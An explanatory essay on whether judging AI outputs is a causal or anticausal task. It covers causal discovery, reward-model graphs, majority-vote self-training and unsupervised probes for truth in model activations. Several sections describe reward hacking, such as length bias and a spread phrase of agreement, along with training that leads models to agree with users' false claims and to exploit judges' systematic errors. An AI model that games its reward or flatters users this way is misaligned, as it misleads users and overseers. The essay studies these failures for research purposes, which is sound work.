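One older family of methods for finding causal direction assumes that the effect is a function of the cause plus independent noise. It fits a curve in each direction and chooses the direction in which the leftover errors depend less on the presumed cause. On a benchmark of 100 real pairs of variables, *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data* reports an accuracy of 63%, give or take 10 points, for one of the best of these methods. The paper also assumes that the two variables have no hidden common cause or feedback between them, and that examples weren't selected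 based on a common effect of both. The assumption of added noise makes sense for temperatures but not for classes such as "cat" and "dog".

Liu and Chan (2018) propose a method for discrete data. They measure how strongly P(X) and P(Y|X) depend on each other, do the same for P(Y) and P(X|Y), and choose the causal direction with the weaker dependence. The method suits variables with a modest number of repeated values, but not photographs, because no single photograph occurs often enough to estimate its probability by counting.

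Most of the methods that Yao, Zhou and colleagues compared with RoCA try to recover a graph of all the variables. These methods did worse than RoCA on both groups of datasets. FCI, the best of them on anticausal data, was right 78.3% of the time there but never on causal data. These methods are at a disadvantage because they classify a dataset as causal only if they find no arrow from the label to any feature. Splice has 60 features, and a mistaken arrow to any one of them is enough for a wrong answer.

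Data from several sources can reveal more about causal direction than a single large dataset can. *Causal de Finetti* (Guo, Tóth and colleagues, 2022) proves that the causal direction between two variables becomes identifiable if the data come from many environments, such as hospitals, and the cause's distribution and the mechanism vary independently across them.

Data show different patterns when labels cause inputs than when inputs cause labels. Suppose the label is an illness that affects 10% of patients in half of the hospitals and 50% in the other half, and that 80% of ill patients and 20% of healthy ones have a fever. Take two patients from the same hospital, and suppose the first has a fever. If the second also has a fever, the first is ill with probability 70%. If the second has none, the probability is 59%, because the hospital is less likely to be one where the illness is common.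 Now suppose the label is instead a doctor's diagnosis that depends only on the fever, and that doctors' habits are unrelated to how common fevers are. Once we know that the first patient has a fever, the second patient's temperature doesn't help predict the first one's diagnosis.

Guo and colleagues prove this result only for variables with a fixed set of values, and hidden common causes remain impossible to tell apart. *Do Finetti* (2024) extends the approach to estimate the sizes of causal effects along with the graph, but presents its algorithm as a proof of concept. To apply this approach to house numbers, a learner would need photographs from many cities and a way to check the same kind of independence between whole images.

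### Asking where the labels came from

Researchers who evaluate these methods work out the right answers from how the data arose, not from statistical patterns in the data. For Pair0070, the experimenter set each face's position on the scale from female to male before anyone judged it, so the face must be the cause. Pair0047 links the number of cars on a German road to whether the day was a working day. *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data* points out that declaring a new holiday would change the traffic, but telling drivers to stay at home would not create a holiday. Predicting the type of day from the traffic is therefore anticausal.

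Castro and colleagues' editing test works the same way for labelled images. Researchers could carry it out by retouching some photographs and asking new annotators to label them. This would show whether the picture affects the recorded label, which is usually obvious already. Whether a separate true label produced the picture depends on facts about the world, such as the plate on the house.

Sometimes one dataset contains both causal directions. *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters* classes predicting a review's sentiment as anticausal, but Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Think Fast and Slow?*, argue that some reviewers list good and bad points first and work out a rating from them. To separate the two groups, they score the sentiment of every sentence. They take the review to be the cause if the star rating is closer to the average over all sentences, and the rating to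 be the cause if it is closer to the average of the most intense sentence and the last one. The second criterion is based on psychologists' finding that quick judgements rely heavily on an experience's peak and end.

By this rule, the review came first in 56% of the Yelp reviews studied, 54% of the Amazon reviews and 39% of the app reviews. The rule puts every review in one group or the other, however small the difference in fit. A reviewer could also form a quick opinion from the peak and end of a meal and still write the text before choosing the stars. Lyu and colleagues had no way to ask the reviewers, so they could not check how often the rule was right.

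## Is judging an AI output a causal or an anticausal task?

Whether judging an AI output is a causal or an anticausal task depends on which property people judge. Reading a house number from a photograph is anticausal, because the digit on the plate helped to produce the image. Judging whether a chatbot's reply was written with an intention to mislead is also anticausal, because the intention came before the reply. Many other judgements of AI outputs are causal. For example, whether a reply is helpful depends on the reply itself, so its helpfulness can't have helped to produce the reply.

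The simplest graph has four variables: the prompt Q, the output X, its true quality Y, and the verdict Ỹ that a person or another model records. The equations are:

- Q = U₁
- X = f(Q, U₂)
- Y = g(Q, X, U₃)
- Ỹ = h(Q, X, U₄)

The input consists of both the prompt and the output, since the same output can suit one prompt and be useless for another. Y does not appear in the last equation because judges see only the text.

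### Quality as an effect of the text

Castro and colleagues' editing test applies to true quality as well as to annotations. Deleting a line from a program may make it fail tests it used to pass, and cutting a rambling reply in half may make it more helpful. By this test, quality is an effect of the text, so predicting quality from the text is a causal task.

The independent mechanisms principle implies that P(Q, X) should contain no information about P(Y | Q, X). Suppose an editor accepts summaries of up to 100 words. A learner with a million unlabelled summaries knows exactly how their lengths vary, for instance that 40% have at most 100 words and 70% have at most 150. But the summaries would be the same if the editor's limit were 150, so the learner needs the editor's verdicts to tell whether 40% or 70% of them are acceptable.

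Whether a program passes a fixed set of tests depends only on the program and the tests, so the clean posterior is 0 or 1 for every program. A judge's doubts come from limited time or skill, whereas a photograph can be too blurred for anyone to tell which digit it shows. If 70% of judges approve a program, either 30% or 70% of them are wrong, depending on whether it passes. The majority is right if most judges can assess that program correctly, which is least likely when the bug is subtle.

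### Properties that come before the text

The same language task can be causal or anticausal, depending on how people collected the data, and *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters* gives examples. Predicting intent from a text is anticausal if writers stated their intent and then wrote the text, but causal if other people read the text and guessed the intent. Question answering can also be either. In SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, annotators wrote questions about passages that had already been selected, so predicting the answer is anticausal. In Natural Questions, annotators answered existing search queries, so the task is causal.

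Suppose a developer tells a model to hide a bug in some of its programs. The instruction helps cause the program, and removing the bug afterwards wouldn't change what the developer asked for. Like house-number photographs, unlabelled programs from this model are a mixture of distributions (two in this case), so their structure might show which programs belong together. But the instruction is only a noisy label for whether a program works, because the model may fail to insert the bug, or may make a mistake nobody asked for.

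Judging answers to factual questions combines both directions. Let A be the correct answer and X the model's output. A is a cause of X, since the fact that Canberra is the capital of Australia, for example, influenced the texts a model learned from and, through them, its output. Inferring A from X is therefore anticausal. But the correctness of X is an effect of both A and X, because it depends on how they compare. Changing "Canberra" to "Sydney" in the output changes its correctness but not A.

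Even here, models with very different accuracy can produce the same distribution of outputs. Suppose the correct answer is "yes" for half of a set of yes-or-no questions and "no" for the other half. A model that is right 80% of the time on each half answers "yes" to half of all the questions, and so does a model that is right 20% of the time on each half.

Causal language fits mathematics less well, because nobody can change the sum of 17 and 25 to see whether the output changes too. The comparison is still useful because the correct sum is fixed in advance and competent work towards it shapes the output.

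### Five judging tasks

The table applies the editing test to five tasks. The classification is an inference from that test, not a published result.

| What people judge | What shapes the output beforehand | Would editing the output change the true label? | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a program passes a fixed set of tests | The prompt | Yes | Causal |
| Whether a reply helps the person who asked | The prompt, which reflects that person's goals | Yes | Causal, with a possible hidden common cause |
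| Whether a factual answer is correct | The correct answer, through the writer's knowledge | Yes | Mixed |
| Whether the writer meant to mislead | The intention | No | Anticausal |
| Whether a developer asked for a hidden flaw | The instruction | No | Anticausal |

In all five tasks, the verdict of a judge who sees only the text is an effect of the text. For the last two, this gives the same chain as plate, photograph and annotator. Researchers can check the last kind of label against a record of the instruction. There may be no such record of an intention, and it may be unclear whether a language model has intentions.

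### Ratings and votes on reviews

Product reviews are the closest case that researchers have studied in detail. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour et al., 2021) considers two labels for a review. Readers vote on whether a review is helpful after reading it, so predicting the votes from the text is causal. The writer's star rating reflects an opinion formed before the review was written, so predicting it from the text is anticausal. Judging whether an AI's reply is helpful resembles voting on a review, because both are judgments of the text rather than of what it describes.

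*Psychologically-Inspired Causal Prompts* (Lyu and Jin, 2023) adds a third process, in which an outside annotator reads the review and infers the writer's rating. A judge does something similar when trying to tell whether an AI's reply was meant to deceive.

Star ratings can also come after the text. Lyu and colleagues sorted reviews by whether the rating or the text seemed to come first, and tested whether this distinction helps language models predict the ratings. They gave six models 1,000 Yelp reviews and compared a plain prompt with two others, one describing a reviewer who chose the stars first and one describing a reviewer who wrote the text first. They measured performance with F1, a score from 0 to 100 that balances false alarms against missed cases.

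The matching story scored higher than the mismatched one for five of the six models on the rating-first reviews, but for only three on the text-first reviews. Much of the improvement over the plain prompt did not depend on giving the right direction. For GPT-4 on rating-first reviews, the plain prompt scored 62.6, the mismatched story 72.5 and the matching story 76.8, so the mismatched story was enough for 10 of the 14 points gained. These results are weak evidence that the models used the causal direction. They don't show what effect unlabelled reviews have, because the experiment didn't train the models on any.

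### Graphs in reward-model research

Developers often train language models on human verdicts. People compare two replies to a prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns to give each reply a score r. The usual formula is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

so a lead of one point means a 73% chance of being preferred. Training then pushes the language model towards replies with high scores. If the reward model has learned to favour the wrong features, such as length, replies can score higher without getting better. Researchers call this reward hacking, and several groups have drawn causal graphs to prevent it. All of these graphs place the text before the reward.

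In *RRM*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) draw a causal graph in which people's preference can be affected by how well each reply meets the needs of the prompt and by artifacts that don't depend on the prompt, such as length or bold type. They prove that ordinary comparisons cannot always show whether artifacts affect the preference. For example, if better replies are always longer, people who prefer quality and people who prefer length will choose the same replies.

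Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, measured a milder version of this problem. They computed preferences from two ratings of each reply, giving truthfulness a weight of one quarter and instruction-following three quarters, and hid the ratings from the reward model. They tested the model on replies where the two qualities tended to conflict. Its accuracy was 64.5% when the qualities were uncorrelated in the training data and 57.8% when their correlation was 0.9. In the full dataset, the correlation was 0.63. The distribution of outputs can therefore affect how much a learner learns from the verdicts, even if that distribution alone contains no information about quality.

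*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) assumes that true quality depends only on the prompt and on certain attributes of the reply, such as relevance and factual accuracy. It also assumes that this dependence would stay the same if the labellers or writers changed, which is close to the independent mechanisms principle. A language model chooses the attributes, so the accuracy of the causal graph depends on how well that model identifies what determines quality.

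In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) use a variational autoencoder, as CausalNL does. They split a network's internal representation of the prompt and reply into "causal" and "non-causal" factors and compute the reward from the causal ones alone. A second network is trained to predict people's preferences from the non-causal factors, and training removes the information that makes this possible from those factors.

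Under this procedure, a factor counts as "causal" if it helps predict the recorded preference. If people favour long replies, length helps predict their preferences, so training could include it among the causal factors. Yang and colleagues nevertheless report that their method makes rewards less sensitive to length and flattery.

*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) presents a causal graph with surface features between the reply and its estimated reward. The graph has no arrow from the reply to the true preference, so it can represent pure reward hacking but not one reply being better than another.

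These papers mostly measure accuracy and sensitivity to irrelevant features. They do not test whether quality is an effect of the text, and a method could score well even if some arrows in its causal graph pointed the wrong way.

### Why the direction matters for removing a bias

Veitch and colleagues show that the direction affects how a learner should correct for an irrelevant feature. Let Z be the feature, say whether a reply is long, and let f(X) be the model's prediction. Ideally, changing Z alone would never change f(X). Nobody observes the same reply at two lengths, so they derive conditions that ordinary data can test:

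- If the label causes the text, f(X) must be independent of Z among examples with the same label.
- If the text causes the label, and a hidden common cause links Z with the label, f(X) must be independent of Z across all examples.

The first condition can apply to causal tasks too if the link instead comes from how researchers selected the examples. Both conditions are necessary but not sufficient.

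The two conditions usually conflict. Suppose 80 of 100 good replies are long, but only 40 of 100 bad ones are. A perfect predictor meets the first condition because it gives all good replies the same score, but it fails the second because 67% of long replies are good, compared with 25% of short ones. Enforcing the second condition would make this predictor worse.

In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to reward models. Their graph runs from the text to the preference, with an extra arrow from the irrelevant feature to the preference. This graph leads to the second condition, but they also tried the first, treating preferred and rejected replies separately.

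In one experiment, they added "Yes, you are right." to the preferred reply with 80% probability and to the rejected reply otherwise. They then trained language models with different reward models and sampled 50 replies to each test prompt. With an ordinary reward model, all 50 replies contained the phrase for 92.7% of the prompts. The second condition reduced this share to 62.6%, and the first to 19.8%.

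Causal direction may explain the difference, though Wang and colleagues don't offer this explanation. When they made the data, they knew which reply was preferred before they placed the phrase, so the label helped to cause the text. Veitch and colleagues recommend the first condition for this case. Other results were more mixed. On film reviews, the first condition reduced bias more than the second, but accuracy fell to about 60%, compared with 74% for the ordinary reward model and 88% for the second condition.

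### Labels that come from a text's history

Some reward-model datasets contain both causal directions. Srivastava and colleagues have a language model rewrite a reply to make one attribute worse, then label the original as better. The intended label comes before the rewritten text, so these examples are anticausal, although quality is an effect of the text in the paper's causal graph. A reward model might learn to recognise signs of deliberate damage instead of poor quality in general. They also have the model improve weak replies, so the rewritten reply isn't always the worse one. Their method raised accuracy on a standard test of reward models by up to 5.4%.

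Liu and colleagues add training examples that use replies written for other prompts. They label a reply written for the prompt as better than one that wasn't, and label two replies from other prompts as a tie. These labels follow from where each reply came from, so no judge has to read the replies. The added examples make up about 70% of the 2.4 million used in training. Accuracy on the same standard test rose from 80.6% to 84.2%, although it fell by 4 points on reasoning questions.

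Liu and colleagues argue that this training removes the arrow from artifacts to preference. But the original comparisons remain in the data, along with any bias toward long replies they contain. The tie rule also treats every quality that doesn't depend on the prompt, including clear writing, as an artifact.

### Judges who also wrote the prompt

Chatbot users often judge replies to prompts they wrote themselves, so their goals influence both the prompt and the judgement. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask about specialised topics and prefer more technical replies.

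They tested the effect on a dataset in which some people had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, each group using its own kind of prompt. Each pair of replies also had an artificial label for the other goal. When the goal always matched the kind of prompt in training, all three reward models they tried were right just under 55% of the time on mismatched examples, hardly better than guessing. Accuracy improved as they included more mismatched examples in training.

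The graph implies that unlabelled prompts can be informative here even though the reply causes the verdict. For example, a question about a rare drug interaction suggests that an expert wrote it and will judge the reply by expert standards. This helps predict the standard, but not whether the reply gives the right dose.

### When past verdicts shape new outputs

Training on human feedback creates another link between outputs and verdicts. The argument below is an inference from the usual training objective, and none of the reward-model graphs above includes this loop. As Liu and colleagues describe it, the objective rewards high scores and penalises distance from the original model, with a weight β. Its ideal solution is

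P_new(x | q) ∝ P_old(x | q) · exp(r(q, x) / β)

Suppose a user makes a false claim, and the original model agrees in half of its replies and corrects the user in the other half. If agreement scores one point higher and β is 0.5, training multiplies the odds of agreement by e², or about 7.4, so 88% of the new replies agree. Someone who knew β and both distributions could calculate the one-point difference without seeing any verdicts.

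The trained model's outputs therefore contain information about how judges respond to outputs, which the independent mechanisms principle would rule out for a causal task. Each verdict is still an effect of the text it concerns. But across rounds of training, the judges' standards act as a hidden common cause of outputs and verdicts. They shaped the earlier verdicts, which shaped the new outputs, and they also shape the new verdicts.

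This helps only as far as the judges are right. Take 1,000 answers, half of them correct. The judges approve 450 of the correct answers and 300 convincing wrong ones. If training leaves only the kinds of answers they approved, the share of correct answers rises from 50% to 60%, while the approval rate rises from 75% to 100%. The judges' error rate is now 100% on wrong answers and 0% on correct ones. The two rates add up to one, so the verdicts no longer carry information about correctness.

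If the judges instead made independent mistakes each time, they would approve 78% of the new answers, and their verdicts would still help to separate correct answers from wrong ones. The damage comes from errors that follow a pattern, because training can exploit them.

Published experiments show parts of this process. In Liu and colleagues' original data, the longer reply was preferred about 60% of the time. A language model trained with the ordinary reward model wrote replies averaging 2,416 characters, compared with 1,723 with their corrected reward model. Wang and colleagues' phrase spread much further than the data alone would suggest, since a model that used it independently in 80% of its replies would almost never produce it 50 times in a row. However, Wang and colleagues had first trained the model to imitate the preferred replies, which also encouraged the phrase. The users' guesses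 in these prompts were correct, so the experiment shows the spread of an approved phrase rather than false agreement.

The loop can also use fewer human verdicts. In *West-of-N* (2024), a preference model labels pairs of the language model's own outputs, and a new reward model trains on both those labels and the original ones. In *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training* (2024), a reward model labels unlabelled pairs, and its confidence determines which to train on. If the reward model is confidently wrong about convincing falsehoods, this selection could keep its errors in the training data.

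Clusters in a trained model's outputs could therefore reflect the model's knowledge, a developer's instructions, or earlier judges' preferences. Comparing them with outputs from before the feedback training would narrow down the possible causes. A cluster that already existed then can't result from those judges' verdicts, although it may still reflect the preferences of the people who wrote and read the original training texts.

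## Do AI outputs group by correctness without labels?

If a language model answers the same arithmetic question 64 times, it may give the right answer 20 times and scatter its mistakes over dozens of different numbers. The right answer is then the most common one, so it can be picked out without labels. Several methods use patterns like this, either in a model's answers or in its internal activations, to label outputs as correct or incorrect. They work best when the model can already answer most of the questions.

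### Training a model on its own votes

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, turned voting into a training method called test-time reinforcement learning. It repeats these steps for each question:

1. The model writes 64 responses, with enough randomness that they differ.
2. A program extracts the final answer from each response and finds the most common one.
3. A response gets a reward of 1 if its answer matches the most common one, and 0 otherwise.
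4. Training on 32 of the responses makes the rewarded ones more likely.

The updated model writes the next set of responses, so the winning answer can change. Zuo and colleagues trained and tested on the same questions, but the method never used the correct answers. The table shows how often a single response was correct before and after training.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen3-8B | LLaMA3.1-8B |
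|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 12.9% → 40.2% | 26.9% → 46.7% | 4.6% → 10.0% |
| AMC (competition maths) | 35.6% → 68.1% | 57.8% → 69.1% | 23.3% → 32.3% |
| MATH-500 (mixed maths) | 46.7% → 83.4% | 82.3% → 89.3% | 48.6% → 63.7% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 29.1% → 27.7% | 48.1% → 53.0% | 30.8% → 34.1% |

On MATH-500, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on answers chosen by voting among its own outputs worked nearly as well as training it on the correct answers. The gains on GPQA were small or negative. GPQA's questions are multiple-choice, so wrong answers are spread over only a few options, and these models often lacked the scientific knowledge needed.

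### Why correct answers agree

Voting makes sense if the correct answer is a common cause of the responses, so that each response is a noisy reading of it. For example, all valid ways of working out a sum give the same number, while unrelated mistakes give different ones.

But all 64 responses come from one model reading one question, so they also resemble the labels of annotators who see the same blurred photograph. Given the model and the question, each response is an independent draw from the same distribution, whatever the correct answer is. With more responses, we can estimate that distribution more precisely, but we can't tell from them whether its most common answer is right.

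Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate these two sources of error. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model gives the right one with probability ρ. If ρ is 0.6, larger votes are wrong less and less often, as with the noisy labels that name a cluster. If ρ is 0.4, they are wrong more often: about 85% of the time with 25 responses and 98% with 101. The probability that a vote of m responses misses the model's own favourite answer is at most

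exp(−2m · (ρ − ½)²)

This shrinks quickly as m grows, whether or not the favourite is correct. Wang and colleagues conclude that a wrong favourite generally cannot be identified without outside supervision, so their method only tries to limit the damage from sampling error. *CoRE* (2026) reports a similar pattern for another alternative to simple voting. That method gained up to 7.5 points when the responses disagreed but made no clear difference when the majority was reliable.

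A misconception can be a common cause too. If most texts about a topic repeat the same mistake, a model trained on them will probably repeat it in most of its responses, and the vote will look decisive.

### What the training improves

Most rewards can be correct even when the winning answers are often wrong. When Zuo and colleagues began training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2024, the vote was right for 37% of the questions, but 92% of the rewards were correct. If the correct answer is 72 and the vote picks 68, a response of 15 still correctly gets a reward of zero.

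The 92% is only about five points better than giving every response a zero, which would have been correct about 87% of the time because the model was right only about 13% of the time. Whenever the vote is wrong, every correct response gets a zero and the responses with the most common wrong answer get the reward.

In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) analyze how training on such rewards changes a model. The training objective has the same form as the one for human feedback, so the ideal update multiplies the odds of the winning answer by e^(1/β), where β is again the weight of the penalty for moving away from the current model. If β is 0.5, a winning answer with 40% of the responses would rise to 83% after one update and 97% after two. Real training moves only part of the way in each step. The update is the same whether or not the winning answer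 is correct. He, Zuo and colleagues prove that if the same answer keeps winning and its share keeps growing, the model ends up giving that answer every time.

They also trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on its own votes for about 17,000 maths problems. At first it did as well as a copy trained on correct answers. Later its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising, and even the most stable settings they found only delayed this collapse to about 1,000 steps. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) finds that the collapse gets worse as the number of training problems grows.

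Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, tracked individual problems for three small models on two maths tests. The models could solve 44.5% of the problems before training and still could afterwards. After training, they could solve just 0.7% that they had failed before, and they got worse at 21.6%.

On MATH-500, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got worse at 53.8% of the problems, while Qwen3-4B got worse at only 0.8%. Many of Llama's losses must have been partial, because its average accuracy still rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose from 52.9% to 89.1%, although it newly learned only 0.4% of the problems. It could already solve 74.4% of them reliably enough for the correct answer to win the vote, and training mainly made its individual responses match that answer.

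Making responses match the initial vote can't explain every gain. In one of Zuo and colleagues' experiments, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B ended up more than 20 points more accurate on AMC than its initial votes. Part of the reason may be that its early failures had little to do with mathematical ability. Before training, the model solved only 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems but 36.3% of the medium ones. Its responses to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens (words or pieces of words), close to the limit of 3,072, so many probably hit the limit before they reached an answer. After training, they averaged 624 tokens, and accuracy on these problems was 71.2%.

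In another experiment, He and colleagues rewarded a model for confidence instead of agreement. They trained it on six problems, one at a time, where the rewarded responses were mostly wrong. The training still corrected its answers to two other problems, so an improvement in accuracy alone doesn't show that the rewards contained information about correctness.

### Looking for truth in the activations

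An older method doesn't use the model's answers at all. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced contrast-consistent search, which looks for a sign of truth in the numbers that a network computes internally. It works on yes-or-no questions:

1. Write each question with both answers, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
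2. Record the model's activations for both texts. Subtract the average of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for "No", so that the added word itself no longer separates them.
3. Train a probe, a small classifier that reads the activations, to output a probability that each text is true. Call these p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No".

The training minimizes

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

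The first part of the formula is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. The second part keeps the probe from answering 50% to everything. As with unnamed clusters, the formula doesn't determine which side means "true", so Burns and colleagues scored each probe using whichever naming gave the higher accuracy.

Averaged over five models and ten datasets, the probes were right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for probes trained on correct labels. In one model, adding questions with wrong answers to the prompt lowered the accuracy of direct answers from 80.4% to 70.9% but did not lower the probe's accuracy.

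Burns and colleagues argued that few features other than truth would be this consistent. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any other yes-or-no property of the questions can score as well on the formula as truth. Let h be 1 for questions with the property and 0 for the rest, and set p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. Both parts of the formula are then zero, the lowest possible value. The same freedom to choose h is why a learner can't recover classes from unlabelled inputs when the classes can have any shape.

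They then showed that real probes do latch on to other properties. They asked a model with 70 billion parameters whether film reviews were positive, and ended each review's prompt with "Banana" or "Shed" at random. The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, and many of them instead predicted perfectly which word was there. When the prompt gave the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. (They may only have detected whether two words in the prompt matched, as Farquhar and colleagues point out.)

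More consistency rules might not fix this. Farquhar and colleagues expect strong models to represent the beliefs of many people and groups, and those beliefs can also be consistent.

### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, use a richer kind of consistency. Their method, internal coherence maximization, searches for a set of labels in which the model could predict each label from all the others. A set of labels gets the score

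α · Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other labelled examples) − number of contradictions

where α sets the balance between the two parts. Calling two different answers to the same sum correct is a contradiction, for example. Without this penalty, giving every example the same label could score well. The search works as follows:

1. Give random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. Pick an example and give it the label that the model finds most likely given the others.
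3. Resolve any contradictions in favour of the labels with the higher score.
4. Keep the change if it raises the score. If it lowers the score, keep it only occasionally, and less often as the search goes on.

Wen and colleagues then trained models on the resulting labels. The table compares the test accuracy of these models with that of contrast-consistent search and of models trained on given labels. The given labels are reference answers, except in the helpfulness task, where each label comes from one person. The second column applies Castro and colleagues' editing test, which is not part of Wen and colleagues' study.

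| Task | Would editing the text change the true label? | Contrast-consistent search | Coherent labels | Given labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this maths solution correct? | Yes | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| Is this answer true? | Yes | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | Yes | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% |
| Which blog post did a man write? | No | not tested | 79.7% | 80.5% |

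On the blog posts, people were right only 60% of the time.

They also used coherent labels to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, it matched an assistant trained on human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety but lower on maths and code. The scores came from a reward model for Claude 4 Opus, so the comparison could miss errors that the reward models share.

In another comparison, coherent labels worked better than equally accurate labels with random errors. Wen and colleagues suspect that coherent labels fit the model's understanding of the task. If so, the errors in those labels also follow a pattern, which a learner can copy more easily than random errors.

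Later work makes these results look less remarkable. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, fine-tuned models on their own first guesses after removing contradictions. This alone nearly matched training on a small set of correct labels for the helpfulness and maths tasks. On helpfulness, a prompt with one randomly labelled example scored within a point of a prompt with several correctly labelled ones. The examples therefore probably showed the model what kind of answer to give rather than which replies were better. On maths, correct labels did matter, and accuracy was about 68% with them and 61% with random labels.

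Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing the original search. In one run on the helpfulness data, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled 256 examples. They suspect the result on true answers is partly inflated, because the contradiction rule for that dataset depended on which answers had the same true label.

### When something else is easier to notice

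The usual test datasets are also unusually convenient. They contain about as many true as false examples, every example has a definite answer, and no other property stands out more than truth. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) introduces datasets without these conveniences. It uses them to test probes and a method related to Wen and colleagues' search that needs less compute, all on Llama 3.1 models. No method did well reliably.

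In one test, the prompt described a character who agreed with a randomly chosen maths solution. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 points, whereas extra punctuation in the solution lowered it by less than 5 points for most of them. In another test, the task was to judge whether politicians' claims and similar statements were factually correct. Nearly every method's predictions matched the statements' political leaning better than their truth.

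Rare failures caused another problem. When at least 99% of the training examples were safe computer commands, no method trained on these examples ranked a safe sequence above a malicious one more than 75% of the time. The larger model reached 87% with a probe trained only on labelled comparisons of numbers, which don't depend on the balance of safe and malicious commands.

The methods' confidence was also about as high on political value statements, which have no objective answer, as on maths. Canavan and colleagues tried combining many probes and adding labels from easier tasks, but this helped only in some cases. They also tested a fix for distracting features proposed in *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), but it did not change their conclusions.

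### Answers that don't form groups

Voting needs a rule for deciding when two answers are the same. This is easy for numbers but hard for essays, since two good essays may share no sentences and several bad ones may share the same clichés. He et al. note that many general tasks have no suitable criterion for voting. Even short answers can be a problem when a question has several valid ones, because a simple vote rewards only the most common of them. *MS-TTRL* (2026) addresses this problem.

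Outside checks can replace agreement in some of these cases. For example, testing a program gives a reward that doesn't depend on how many other responses contain the same bug. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses outside tools to correct votes when a popular answer is wrong.

### Does success mean that correctness caused the outputs?

Agreement among maths responses fits an anticausal reading, in which the correct answer helps produce the responses. But Wen and colleagues' method did well both at identifying the gender of blog writers, which comes before the text, and at judging helpfulness, which is an effect of the text. If causal direction decided where these methods work, the method should have failed on helpfulness.

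The independent mechanisms principle rules out learning what people find helpful from the distribution of replies alone. Methods that work without labels can use more than that distribution, because the model was already trained on vast amounts of text in which people praise, correct and criticize one another's writing. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) therefore calls these methods semi-supervised if we count the model's earlier training. Information about correctness can come from that training even when the new outputs add none.

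A failed test by Wen and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They made pairs of poems in which exactly one mentioned the sun, and defined that one as better. The poems therefore fell into two clear groups that matched the labels perfectly, but the method did no better than guessing because the model had not learned to associate mentioning the sun with better poems.

Outputs are therefore most likely to group usefully by correctness when answers are short, each question has one correct answer, and the model gives that answer more often than any single wrong answer. Most of these experiments used models far weaker than the best current ones, and stronger models should meet the last condition on more questions. But we can't tell from the outputs alone which questions meet it, so some of the most common answers still need an outside check.
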